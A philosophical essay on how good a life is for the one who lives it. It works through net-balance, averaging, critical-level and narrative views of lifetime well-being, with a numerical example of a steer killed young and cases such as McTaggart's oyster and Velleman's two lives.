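# The Value of a Life for the One Who Lives It: Net Balance, Comparison, and Whether a Short Good Life Can Make Up for Its Ending

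## What it means for a life to be good for the one who lives it

The personal value of a life is how good or bad that life is for the individual who lives it. Philosophers also call this well-being, welfare or prudential value. They use these words to cover not only health but everything that makes a life go well or badly for that individual, whatever those things turn out to be. Well-being can be negative, and for someone in terrible and unending agony it is far below zero. Much of ethics depends on the idea, since to benefit someone is to raise their well-being and to harm someone is to lower it. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, adds that people have well-being in mind when they reward, punish, envy or pity one another.

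"Happiness" is an older name for well-being, and a more confusing one, because in ordinary speech it usually means a passing feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, "well-being" is also the better word because a plant's life might go well for the plant, but calling a plant happy stretches the language too far.

### Personal and impersonal value

Serenity is a good quality in a Vermeer painting, but it isn't good for the painting, though it may be good for the people who look at it. Something has personal value when it is good or bad for a particular individual, and impersonal value when it makes the world better or worse, whether or not it is better or worse for anyone. To illustrate the difference, Heathwood suggests that some people may deserve to be badly off, so that a cruel man's misery makes his life worse but the world better, and that a beautiful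 object may make the world better even if nobody will ever enjoy it. We can draw the distinction even if we reject both suggestions, as long as we understand them. The two kinds of value usually go together, and some philosophers, called welfarists, hold that well-being is the only thing that makes a situation good.

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the phrase "good for me" is confused. When a man calls a pleasure good for him, Moore thought, he can mean only that the pleasure is good or that it is good that he gets it, so "for him" adds nothing. If that were right, we could ask how much good a life adds to the world, but not how good it is for the person living it. Thomas Hurka revived the argument in 2021 and Eden Lin answered it in 2025. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Moore assumes what he set out to prove, that "good" alone is enough for every judgement of value,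 but this shows only that his argument is inconclusive. A better reason to keep the phrase is that a cruel man's misery, even if it is a good thing, is still bad for him, and it is hard to see how to describe his loss without saying so.

The distinction also applies to whole lives. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, uses "a good life" to mean a life that is good for the person who lives it, and treats its impersonal value as a separate question. A couple could consistently believe that having another child would not improve the world and that the child's life would be very good for the child.

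A life does not have to be morally good to be good for the person who lives it. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, argues that if the two were the same property, the wicked could never flourish and the virtuous could never have lives that went badly for them. He argues similarly that if a life's meaning and its value for the person were the same, a richly meaningful life could not be any better for the person living it, yet a great composer with a toothache would surely be better off without it. A life can also have a tragic beauty or a satisfying plot without going well for the person living it. Raibley allows that virtue or meaning might always make a life better for the person living it, as many ancient philosophers believed of virtue, but each would still be distinct from the life's value for that person.

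A life can be useful to others without being good for the one who lives it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose account of abortion is the subject of Pełka's *Ronald Dworkin o prawie do aborcji*, divided the value of a life into subjective, instrumental and intrinsic value. A life has instrumental value if it is useful to other people, as when a chemist lives in pain and loneliness but leaves behind a drug that saves thousands. One criticism of Dworkin, in *The Values of Life*, is that he fails to distinguish two meanings of "intrinsic". Pleasure has intrinsic value in the sense that it is good for a person in itself, apart from anything it leads to. A painting that nobody will ever see has intrinsic value, if it has any, in the sense that it is good without being good for anybody. Someone who calls life intrinsically valuable may mean either, but only the first sense concerns personal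 value.

### What makes a life good

Philosophers disagree about which things are good for an individual in themselves. Most sort the answers as Derek Parfit did in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. According to hedonism, pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself and pain the only thing that is bad. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what they want. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

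The theories disagree about one of Heathwood's cases, in which a woman wants to climb all the tallest peaks in the world and has little interest in pleasure. Suppose she climbs them, and the climbing brings her more pain than enjoyment. A hedonist has to say that those years were bad for her. A desire theorist will say they were good for her, since she got what she most wanted. A list theorist's answer will depend on whether achievement is on the list.

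All of these philosophers can still ask how good her life was as a whole, and Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, describes how they would answer. A hedonist subtracts the pain in the life from the pleasure. Some desire theorists do the same with frustrated and satisfied desires, while others ask which of two lives the person would prefer after experiencing both from the inside. Perfectionists, who think that our good lies in fulfilling our nature, ask how fully the person did so. Not all of these methods are sums, but each can be used to evaluate the whole life.

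These theories also apply to other animals. On the most common view, a single theory covers every individual whose life can go well or badly, though some philosophers want one account for humans and another for other animals. A cow feels pleasure and pain, and it wants to eat and to stay near the herd. A list theorist would presumably give it a shorter list than ours, one that includes companionship but not scientific knowledge.

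### A moment and a whole life

Judgements of well-being can be about a moment or a longer stretch of time, up to a whole life. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, notes that people say both that a friend is doing well just now and that she had a good year or a good life. Both judgements are about what is good for her, but they can easily differ, since a woman with a splendid life behind her may be having a dreadful week. According to King, in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, momentary well-being concerns the state a person is in at a time, whereas the goodness of a life, or lifetime well-being, concerns the series of events that make up the life.

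Philosophers disagree about how well-being at particular times relates to the well-being of a whole life. Bramble imagines a very large number of people who each have one short, mild headache. Each is worse off while it lasts, but he argues that none has a worse life because of it. Anyone who thinks lifetime well-being is the sum of well-being at each moment must say instead that each life is worse by a tiny amount. Bramble's claim looks less plausible if one person has all the headaches. Several thousand of them would surely make a life worse, and it would be odd if no single headache did any of the damage. Velleman also doubts that a good life is just a string of good years, but because he thinks the order of the good and bad years matters. Bramble later argued that only whole lives can properly be assessed, and Ben Bradley has defended assessing well-being at particular times against him.

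### Worth starting and worth continuing

When people call a life "worth living", they usually mean that it is good on balance for the one who lives it. In *The Neutrality of Life*, for instance, a life is worth living if and only if its overall value is above zero. A few writers use the phrase differently. Smuts, in *Welfare, Meaning, and Worth*, argues that there is more to a life's being worth living than welfare. Even in its usual sense, the phrase can apply to an entire life, as when a couple decides whether to conceive a child, or only to the part that is left, as when a patient decides whether to accept another operation.

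Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, uses numbers to set out when a patient's life is worth continuing. Leak compares the value that the rest of the life would have from a chosen time with death at that time, which counts as zero. If the rest would come to +100, the life is worth continuing, and if it would come to −100, it is not. Earlier events don't enter into the sum, so the rest of a life can be bad even when the whole is good, or the reverse. For example, if a man's life is worth +200 up to the age of eighty and his last months, which are painful, come to −10, his life was well worth starting but is no longer worth continuing at eighty. If a child's first five years come to −40 and the rest of a short life to +30, the life is worth continuing at five, although the whole comes to −10.

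These cases need only one zero point for well-being, but some philosophers set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, observes that most people think life without a limb is well worth continuing, yet many of them think it better not to create somebody who will lack a limb. Bayne (2010), in *In Defence of Genethical Parity*, calls the use of two standards the dual-benchmark view and rejects it. He defends parity, the view that the same level of well-being makes a life worth starting and worth continuing. Roughly, a life meets this standard if its goods will outweigh its harms.

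Bayne's main objection to a higher bar is that nobody has found a good place to set it. Laura Purdy wants every child to have a normal opportunity for a good life, and depending on what "normal" means, that could imply that a large share of the world's children should never have existed. John Harris writes of an obligation to avoid creating people who will have disease or injury, but nearly everyone will have one or the other. The average for the species fails too, because it has risen over the centuries, and it is hard to believe that a medieval peasant's life became less worth starting when later people lived better. Bayne also suspects that the intuition about limbs reflects a different thought, such as that parents who must choose between two possible children should have the one who would fare better. That can be true even when both lives would be well worth starting. He still grants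 that there is something to the intuition, and his arguments count more against particular bars than against the idea that there is a gap.

Benatar sets the standard for a good life so high that no life containing any pain meets it, but he denies that this makes death better than continuing to live. Leak replies that Benatar also thinks human lives are very poor in quality, and that if he is right, most people's futures are mostly bad too. Benatar's premises would then imply that most lives are not worth continuing. Leak notes that one might take such a striking result as a reason to reject the premises.

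### The steer

An example with invented figures illustrates these distinctions. A steer, a castrated bull raised for beef, lives for 2 years. Its life contains 20 units of good and 5 units of bad, a balance of +15, where a unit is an amount of whatever is in fact good or bad for a steer. Nobody has an instrument that can count such units. The farmer then kills the steer painlessly. Had the farmer let it live, it would have lived to the age of 12, and its whole life would have contained 120 units of good and 30 of bad, a balance of +90.

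| | Years | Good | Bad | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The life it had | 2 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| The life it would have had | 12 | 120 | 30 | +90 |
| The part it lost | 10 | 100 | 25 | +75 |

The ages are realistic. Modern producers normally kill beef cattle at about one and a half to two years for the best yield, according to *Animal Use Strategies in the Longshan Mountain Region of Northern China*, which compares ancient herds with modern practice. *Assessment of Longevity and Lifetime Productivity of Local Cattle Breeds* gives the natural life expectancy of cattle as about 20 years. In *Using Random Regression Models to Genetically Evaluate Functional Longevity Traits*, the North American Angus cattle that died naturally did so at 9.75 years on average. In other respects, the animal in the case fares better than many real cattle. In particular, its painless death leaves out transport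 and slaughter, which Scherer, Tomasik and colleagues (2017) rate at zero on a quality scale from 0 to 1 in *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*.

Each year in either life brings 10 units of good and 2.5 of bad, so the longer life is better only because it is longer. The +15 is a personal value, so it doesn't include the price of the beef or the pleasure of the people who eat it. At age two the steer had a life worth continuing, because another +75 was still to come. On Bayne's view the life was also worth starting, but on Benatar's it was not, because it contained 5 units of bad.

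The value of the steer's life is +15 if goods and bads can be added and subtracted, and if zero marks the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The life seems good compared with none, since 15 is more than nothing, but a steer that never exists has no life, so it is unclear what one would be comparing. The steer got a sixth of the good balance it could have had by living 12 years. One might think this makes its life a poor one, or that the life was good and only the death was bad.

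People who measure animal welfare already have to decide whether and how to count an early death. Scherer and colleagues offer three indicators for comparing foods. The first leaves out premature death, the second counts the fraction of the normal lifespan that the animal lost, and the third weights that fraction by the species' intelligence and self-awareness. If the normal lifespan were 12 years, the steer's early death would add nothing to the loss on the first indicator and five-sixths of a life on the second. None of the three counts the +15, because they record only losses, and the best possible life scores zero.

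The farmer might want to set the +15 against the harm of the killing. Without the trade in beef the steer would never have existed, and it had two years that were good for it. The hardest of these questions is whether those years count in favour of the person who killed it, since the killing also deprived the steer of the +75.

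## Adding up the good and subtracting the bad

The steer's +15 comes from taking 5 units of bad away from 20 units of good. This way of valuing a life is the balance account, which holds that a life's personal value is the sum of the goods in it minus the sum of the bads. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, held the simplest version, the hedonist's, which counts only pleasure and pain. With g standing for each good and b for each bad, the general formula is

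V = (g₁ + g₂ + …) − (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Pluralists, who think that several kinds of thing are good for us, can use the same formula and count friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure. They should count only things that are good for someone in themselves. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, lists mint chocolate chip ice cream among good things but adds that it is good at most for what it leads to, such as pleasure. Someone who counted both the ice cream and the pleasure of eating it would count the same good twice.

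If we can say how well a life is going at each moment, we can also draw the account as a curve that runs above a zero line while things go well for the individual and below it while they go badly. The life's value is the area above the line minus the area below it, or V = ∫ w(t) dt, where w(t) is well-being at time t and the integral runs from the start of the life to its end. The steer's curve averages 7.5 units a year, so the area is 15 after 2 years and 90 after 12. The curve and the sum give the same total as long as every good and bad happens at some particular time. They can differ if, for example, a novelist's life goes better because her book succeeds after her death, since a sum can include that success but the curve ends when she dies.

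It is easy to confuse the height of the curve, which is well-being at a given time, with the area under it, which is the total. In Brown's example, a hare starts a race fast and then tires. It runs more slowly in the second half, but its total distance still grows with every stride. Someone whose pain never stops but slowly eases is doing better each year, while the life as a whole keeps getting worse, because each year adds more pain to the total.

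The balance account assumes that goods and bads share a unit, so that we can subtract one from the other. It also assumes that enough good can outweigh any bad, and that the value of a whole life is the sum of the values of its parts. Someone can reject one of these three premises and keep the others, so I will discuss them separately.

### Pain and pleasure on one scale

Suppose you spend a pleasant evening drinking with friends and wake up with a hangover. The episode was good for you on balance if the pleasure was more good than the hangover was bad. Brown thinks this sounds suspiciously like saying that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft.

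One way to weigh the good in a life against the bad is to compare amounts of pleasure and pain. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that we can roughly compare them by intensity. Nurses ask patients to rate their pain out of ten, and the answers are useful even though nobody knows whether one patient's three matches another's. We can also compare pains with pleasures, since the pain of torture is plainly more intense than the pleasure of listening to the Beatles. Thomas Hurka suggests that a pleasure and a pain of similar intensity take up a similar amount of our attention.

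Mathison argues that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good, so a stubbed toe can lower someone's well-being more than an equally intense enjoyment of a song raises it. Most philosophers have assumed that equally intense pleasures and pains cancel out. G. E. Moore pointed out in 1903 that this would make ethics simpler, but that we have no reason to expect ethics to be that simple. Mathison also thinks that the worst pains are more intense than any pleasure human beings can feel. If so, the worst pains in a life could be hard to make up for even if equally intense pains and pleasures mattered equally.

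Brown uses two simple lives to show that unequal weights cause a problem for the balance account. Suppose pain counts double, so that a life with x units of pleasure and y units of pain is worth x − 2y. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth 12 − 16 = −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth 1 − 4 = −3. If a good life is one with more pleasure than pain, the first life is good and the second is bad. But the first is worth less, and a good life can't be worse than a bad one.

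The obvious reply is that a good life has more good than bad, and that 8 units of pain contain 16 units of bad. Brown then asks what it means for some pain to be more bad than some pleasure is good. The natural explanation is that a life with just that pain and that pleasure would be bad. But this is circular, because we would be using "more bad than good" to explain what a bad life is, and a bad life to explain what "more bad than good" means.

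I think we can avoid this problem if we measure pleasure and pain by intensity, which involves no value judgement, and find their weights by comparing lives. Pain counts double if adding 2 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain to any life leaves it as good as it was. This test only requires us to judge whether one life is better than another or equally good, so we don't need to know first which lives are good. We would still need to decide where zero is. Brown notes that someone who weights pain more heavily could put it at an empty life, with no pleasure and no pain, and then (12, 8) comes out bad, as it should.

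The choice of weight makes a large difference to the net balance of the steer's life. Suppose the steer's goods are all pleasures and its bads are all pains, measured in units of equal intensity.

| Weight of pain | Life of 2 years | Life of 12 years | The 10 years it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 − 5 = +15 | 120 − 30 = +90 | +75 |
| 2 | 20 − 10 = +10 | 120 − 60 = +60 | +50 |
| 5 | 20 − 25 = −5 | 120 − 150 = −30 | −25 |

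If pain counts twice as much as pleasure, the steer's life is still good and its death still deprives it of a lot. If pain counts five times as much, both lives are bad and the longer one is worse. The change comes at a weight of 4, where every year is worth exactly nothing. People who object to farming might want to say both that the steer's life was bad for it and that the farmer deprived it of a good future. But if the steer's later years would have been like its earlier ones, any weight on pain that makes its life bad also makes its early death a benefit to it. Both complaints could be true of a real animal whose later years would have been better than its first two.

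### Suffering that nothing makes up for

Even with a weight of 5, enough pleasure can make up for any pain. In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) calls this assumption the offsetting premise and complains that the people who rely on it seldom justify it. One example is a rollercoaster life, which contains any amount of unbearable agony and a great deal of happiness. If there is enough happiness, the balance account implies that this life is better for the person than a completely untroubled one.

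Not everyone accepts the premise. Many people think that no amount of happiness could make up for torture, though it could make up for a headache. On that view the steer's life is still worth +15 unless some of its suffering was extreme. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *on purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf goes further and thinks that pleasure is good and suffering is bad but that they can't cancel each other out. The steer would then have 20 units of good and 5 of bad that couldn't be combined into a single balance. We could still say that a life with more pleasure and less pain was better, but we couldn't rank the steer's 12-year life against its 2-year one, since the longer life has more of both.

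Minimalists, whose views Ajantaival explores, deny that there are any independent goods. According to Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, an experience is bad for us to the extent that we crave a change in it, and a state without cravings is already perfect. Christoph Fehige holds that frustrated preferences are bad for us but that we gain nothing from acquiring a new preference and then satisfying it. If only pain counted, the steer's short life would be worth −5 and its long one −30, and no life could score above zero.

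Nearly everyone agrees that a greater bad can outweigh a smaller one, as when a doctor treats the worst injuries first and leaves minor pains for later. Ajantaival's best argument is that this doesn't show that creating some pleasure can make up for an agony it does nothing to relieve. This is right, so the second claim needs its own defence. A more doubtful argument is that many people who look closely at their experience find only relief from discomfort or boredom, and nothing that is the opposite of suffering. Others find delight, for instance when an unexpected piece of music gives them pleasure that they weren't missing a moment before. I don't see how introspection could settle this.

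The main problem with minimalism is what it implies about early death. If only experienced suffering counts, then a painless death, considered by itself, is good for anyone who would have had even one headache later, however happy the rest of their life would have been. Ajantaival replies that a life can be worth protecting for its effects on others, and that minimalists who count frustrated preferences or ruined projects can say that death makes us worse off. But a child who dies at three has few projects to ruin, and the main thing she loses seems to be the good life ahead of her.

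The view that only extreme suffering is beyond compensation avoids this problem, and it is consistent. We could rank lives by their extreme suffering and consider everything else only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. The difficulty is deciding how much suffering counts as extreme. Pummer raises a problem of this kind for pluralists who say that enough pain limits how good a life without pleasure can be, no matter how much knowledge or friendship it contains. Suppose the limit applies from 1,000 units of pain, and compare a life with 999 units to one with 1,000. If we keep adding equal amounts of knowledge to both, the first life can become as good as we like, while the second stays under the limit. A tiny difference in pain can therefore make one life better than the other by any margin. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity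 and finds it very hard to believe.

Extreme suffering raises the same problem, because pains shade into one another by degrees. Even if the boundary is vague, Pummer points out that on the leading theory of vagueness there is still a sharp boundary somewhere, though no particular boundary is definitely the right one. Risk makes things harder. A participant in *infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether anyone would choose ten years of annoying pain to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Someone who puts avoiding excruciating pain before avoiding any lesser pain, and gives the same priority to avoiding every chance of it, has to say yes.

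*The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives a different argument, which starts from plausible-looking principles and concludes that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering of a certain depth. The argument compares populations, in which the people who suffer may not be the people who are happy, so one might think that nobody has compensated the sufferers. Within a single life the same person has both, so the conclusion is easier to accept for populations than for single lives. I think the case against offsetting is strongest for the worst suffering and much weaker for the ordinary aches and disappointments that most lives contain.

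### The oyster and the composer

Adding up value over time also has a strange result. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of rich human life with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and would eventually be a million times better if it continued.

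Roger Crisp's version, from *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), is better known, and BLTC Research reproduces part of it online. An angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, and the life of an oyster that feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. You ask to be Haydn. The angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

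Course notes from the University of Colorado assign numbers to a similar choice. Eighty wonderful years at 100 units a year come to 8,000. A life of 100,000 years at 0.1 units a year, with plain mashed potatoes for food and elevator music for entertainment, comes to 10,000. On the balance account, the dull life overtakes the wonderful one after 80,000 years. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Derek Parfit also imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, in which every day is barely worth living. His example is the one-life counterpart of his Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives.

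Some people accept McTaggart's conclusion. In *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blogger argues that it is better to be the oyster "by orders of magnitude". Most of us would still choose to be Haydn, although we are bad at imagining 100,000 years and may be picturing a dull afternoon instead. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, sets out four ways to resist the conclusion.

One response is that an oyster's pleasures don't add up over time, because the oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. Each pleasure is good for the oyster when it happens, but having more of them doesn't give it more good overall. The same may be true of the steer, which may have little or no conception of its own future. If its pleasures don't add up, then neither the +15 nor the +75 measures anything that was good for it. But the same reasoning would apply to pain, and it is hard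 to believe that ten years of pain would be no worse for a steer than one day of it.

Kraut also considers capping the value of the oyster's pleasures. They might stop being good for it after a while, or each new pleasure might add less than the last, so that the total never passes a limit. Caps have odd effects when a life also contains pain. Suppose the steer's pleasures stopped adding anything once they reached 100 units, while its pains went on adding 2.5 units a year. Its pleasures would reach the cap at age 10. By age 40 its pains would also total 100 units, and from then on its life would be bad overall, even though every year had felt the same. We could cap pain too, but then after some point another century of toothache would make almost no difference.

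Kraut thinks human goods belong to a higher order than the oyster's pleasures, so that enough of them is better than any amount of mild pleasure. In the same way, a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers. Kraut thinks the superiority of human goods needs no further explanation, because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident. Parfit says something similar about the Century of Ecstasy. He grants that each drab day has some value but denies that any number of them could be as good for him as the century.

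Parfit also saw the main objection. Music declines along a fairly smooth scale from Mozart to muzak, with Haydn nearly as good as Mozart and other music nearly as good as Haydn, even though Mozart and muzak may seem to be in different categories. Most people would trade 80 years at 100 units a year for 160 years at 99. If we keep doubling the length and giving up one unit a year, after 99 trades we reach an immensely long life at 1 unit a year. If every trade was an improvement, that life must be better than the first. Anyone who thinks it is worse has to say that at least one trade was a mistake, although each doubled the length of the life for a slight drop in quality. Rachels's 1998 dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, offers another way to avoid this conclusion by arguing that "hedonically better than" is not transitive. Each life in a chain could then be better than the one before it, although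 the last was worse than the first. But then we can't assign each life a number for how good it is, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers, and we must give up the balance account.

Another objection to summing concerns a person's goals. *How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) uses the example of Jack, who wants to specialise in treating substance abuse. In one version of his life, four years go worse and his total well-being is lower, yet given his goal, his life is arguably better as a whole. The balance account can handle this case if reaching his goal is one of the goods in the sum. It has more trouble if the order of events matters in its own right, as *Well-Being and Time* maintains.

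### Averages and critical levels

One way to avoid ranking a long enough oyster life above Haydn's is to judge a life by its average well-being per year. Haydn's average is far above the oyster's however long the oyster lives. But both of the steer's possible lives average 7.5 units a year, so on this measure they would be equally good, and being killed at two would not have been worse for it.

Other results of averaging are worse. Suppose a woman has 40 years at 10 units a year and then 40 years at 9. Her average falls from 10 to 9.5, which implies that she would have been better off dying at 40, even though her next 40 years were very good. If a man has 40 years at −10 and then 40 at −8, his average rises from −10 to −9, which implies that 40 more years of misery improved his life. Brown uses cases like these against averaging. Andrew Lee adds another in *The Neutrality of Life*: a one-minute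 life with a slightly higher average than an excellent life of normal length would be the better life. Lee also considers a compromise in which extra years count almost fully in short lives and less and less in long ones. This avoids the problem of the one-minute life, but it implies that adding a few bad years to a life can be better than adding many mildly good ones.

Another way to avoid ranking the oyster's life higher is to set a critical level. We still add up the years but subtract a fixed amount, α, for each one, so a year adds value only if its own value exceeds α. If α is 1, the 100,000 dull years total 10,000 − 100,000 = −90,000, and the 80 wonderful years total 8,000 − 80 = 7,920. Brown points out that this can make pain preferable to mild pleasure. Ten years at −5 units a year would add −50 − 10 = −60 to a life, while a hundred years at +0.1 would add 10 − 100 = −90, so the ten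 painful years would be the better future. Any critical level above 7.5 also makes both of the steer's possible lives bad, even though each year contains four times as much good as bad.

I find these results harder to accept than the conclusion that a very long, mildly pleasant life is better than Haydn's. The oyster's life comes out better only if it lasts longer than any animal will ever live, whereas averaging gives the wrong answer about ordinary people who die at 40. For lives as long as those of humans and cattle, adding up the good and subtracting the bad is a reasonable approximation.

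### Whether being alive is a good in itself

So far, a life's value has depended only on the good and bad things in it. Thomas Nagel thought that life also has value apart from these. In *Death* (1970), he wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". Life could then be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. If being alive added 1 unit a year, the steer's short life would be worth 17 units, its long one 102, and the part it lost 85.

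In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee argues that this can't be right, because however we relate the value of being alive to the length of a life, we get an unacceptable result. For example, if a life lasts 73 years, roughly the world's life expectancy in 2020, and has a balance of −1 unit a year, its contents are worth −73 units. If Nagel would say that this life is just barely worth living, then being alive for 73 years must add slightly more than 73 units, which I will round to 73.

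If each year of life adds 1 unit of value whatever it contains, a life of 10,000 years containing only a neutral experience of grey would be worth 10,000 units. An excellent life of 73 years whose contents add another 100 units a year would be worth 7,300 + 73 = 7,373. The grey life would be better, and an endless grey life would be infinitely good.

Perhaps, instead, every life gets the same bonus of 73 units, however long it lasts. The grey life is then worth only 73. But a one-minute life containing nothing but 72 units of suffering would be worth living. Its suffering would be about 38 million times as intense as in the 73-year life, because 73 years contain about that many minutes.

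The best option for Nagel is in between, with the value of being alive growing with length but levelling off towards a maximum, c. Lee writes this as c × τ / (τ + n), where τ is the length of the life in years and n is the length at which a life gets half the maximum. For every n, we can set c so that 73 years of life are worth 73 units. The table compares the endless grey life with a good life of 73 years, which has a balance of +1 unit a year and is worth 73 + 73 = 146 for every n. The last column gives the most suffering that a one-year life could contain and still be just about worth living.

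| n (years) | Endless grey life | Good life of 73 years | Suffering in a one-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 73.7 | 146 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 93 | 146 | 4.4 |
| 73 | 146 | 146 | 2.0 |
| 7,300 | 7,373 | 146 | 1.0 |

If n is small, a year of terrible suffering is worth living. If n is large, an endless grey life is much better than a good human life. Lee focuses on a middle value, n = 73. At that value, the grey life is as good as the good life (slightly better, once we add back the tiny bit we dropped), and a one-year life that is twice as bad per year as the original is worth living.

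I think Nagel's defender does best with an n of about 20, which Lee doesn't discuss. The good life is then clearly better than the grey one, and the worst one-year life worth living is about four times as bad per year as a life the defender already accepts, which isn't obviously absurd. However, a 73-year life with a small positive balance of 0.2 units a year would be worth 14.6 + 73 = 87.6, which is less than the 93 of the endless grey life. The defender would have to say that an eternity with nothing in it is better than a modestly good human life. This counts against the view, though less than the problems at either end of the table.

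The defender could also say that being alive adds value only in proportion to the goods in the life, so it adds nothing to the grey life. Lee replies that the value then seems to come from those goods, not from being alive.

If being alive is neutral, it doesn't follow that we may kill. Lee notes that someone might have a right to life because life makes other goods possible. He also suggests that some people who share Nagel's intuition may have misjudged what the lives they have in mind contain. A bedridden man with more pain than pleasure may be sure that his life is worth living. He may be right because he enjoys his grandchildren's visits and wants to know how their lives turn out, and a tally of his pleasures and pains could easily leave out part of what this is worth to him.

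## Whether the order and story of a life change its value

On the balance account, it makes no difference whether a life's good years come early or late, because a sum is the same in any order. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well*, calls this kind of view atomism. Atomists think how good a life is depends only on how good or bad its moments are for the one who lives it, while holists think something else matters too, such as the order of the moments or the story that connects them.

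### Two lives with the same total

The best-known argument for holism comes from Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*, which compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves, with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through a series of disasters into a miserable old age. Velleman asks us to suppose that every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other. He thinks most people would still say the improving life is better for the person who lives it.

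Hersch and Weltman assign numbers to such a pair of lives in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. They take Benjamin Button, the Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backwards, and give him a twin who ages normally. Forwards Button gets 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 as a young adult, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button gets the same amounts in the opposite order, so each life totals 52. If Velleman is right, that total can't fully capture the value of both lives.

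Michael Slote had already suggested that goods count for more when they come late. Velleman disagrees. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about the rest of his life and can have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties. The politician probably wouldn't care much which, but he would if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long climb and the earlier one just before a collapse. Velleman concludes that what matters is how events bear on one another. Connie Rosati, in *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), calls this a narrative relation, in which a later event affects the meaning of an earlier one.

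Suppose the politician struggles for years and then wins an election. Alternatively, he wins the lottery after those years and retires, and is just as well off from day to day as he would have been in office. Velleman thinks the first life is better, because the election makes the years of struggle worthwhile and the lottery makes them pointless. Similarly, ten bad years of marriage may end in divorce and a happy second marriage, or the couple may work through their problems and become happy together. The bad years are equally bad in both cases, but in the second they contribute to the later happiness. Velleman also points out that we want people to learn from their misfortunes. If only the total mattered, they would have no reason to prefer this to learning just as much from a book.

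On this view, a woman's happy adulthood might make up for her miserable childhood without making the childhood any less bad. She gains a further good, which belongs to her life as a whole. Velleman adds that no formula could calculate this good from the amounts of well-being and their dates, because the election and the lottery would produce the same curve.

One of his arguments is weaker. He says that if we simply add up the value of the years, an unhappy childhood permanently lowers the highest value a life can reach, and he doesn't think the first chapters of a biography set any such limit. But the limit means only that the best life with fifteen years of misery in it is worse than the best life without them. That seems true, and the rest of the life can still go well or badly.

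### Defending the sum

Hersch and Weltman recount Fred Feldman's reply on behalf of hedonism. If the two Buttons notice which way their lives are going, Forwards Button presumably enjoys the improvement and Backwards Button is unhappy about the decline, so their totals aren't equal after all. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the direction could have done either of them any good or harm. This will convince hedonists, but someone who thinks a secret betrayal can harm a man who never finds out could say the same of a decline he never notices.

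Hersch and Weltman's own explanation, which doesn't depend on hedonism, is that we imagine living the two lives from the inside and looking ahead. At the end of young adulthood, Forwards Button has 35 units still to come and Backwards Button has 7. Anyone would rather have the 35, but this is a preference for more well-being, not for an upward slope. If Backwards Button could switch to his twin's future at that point, his life would be worth 45 + 35 = 80, and its curve would be a V. They also imagine a genie who offers to replace five years of suffering in your past with five years of happiness. It would be strange to refuse because you wanted your life to slope upwards.

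The genie is a good argument against valuing the slope itself, which Velleman doesn't do. A better test of his view would be a genie who offers a couple ten easy years in place of the ten bad ones they had before their marriage flourished. Some couples would refuse, because they think their happiness grew out of what they went through. If the genie promised that they would be exactly as happy afterwards, many would probably accept. That would show that redeeming ten bad years is worth less than not having them, although redeeming them could still be better than wasting them.

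Other philosophers agree that stories matter but try to fit them into the sum. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, treats an upward slope as only a sign that the events in a life are related in valuable ways. He thinks these relations change how good the events were. On his view, winning the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, did O. J. Simpson less good because public disgrace followed it. Hersch and Weltman, in *A New Well-Being Atomism*, also try to make room for stories in a theory on which only moments count. Stephen Campbell argues in *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) that a life's shape can be good or bad for us only at particular moments, if at all.

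The trouble with Dorsey's view is that we couldn't know how well Simpson was doing on the night of the award until we knew what happened decades later. The balance account can avoid this by counting "having one's struggles rewarded" as one more good without giving it a date, just as it can count a novelist's success after her death.

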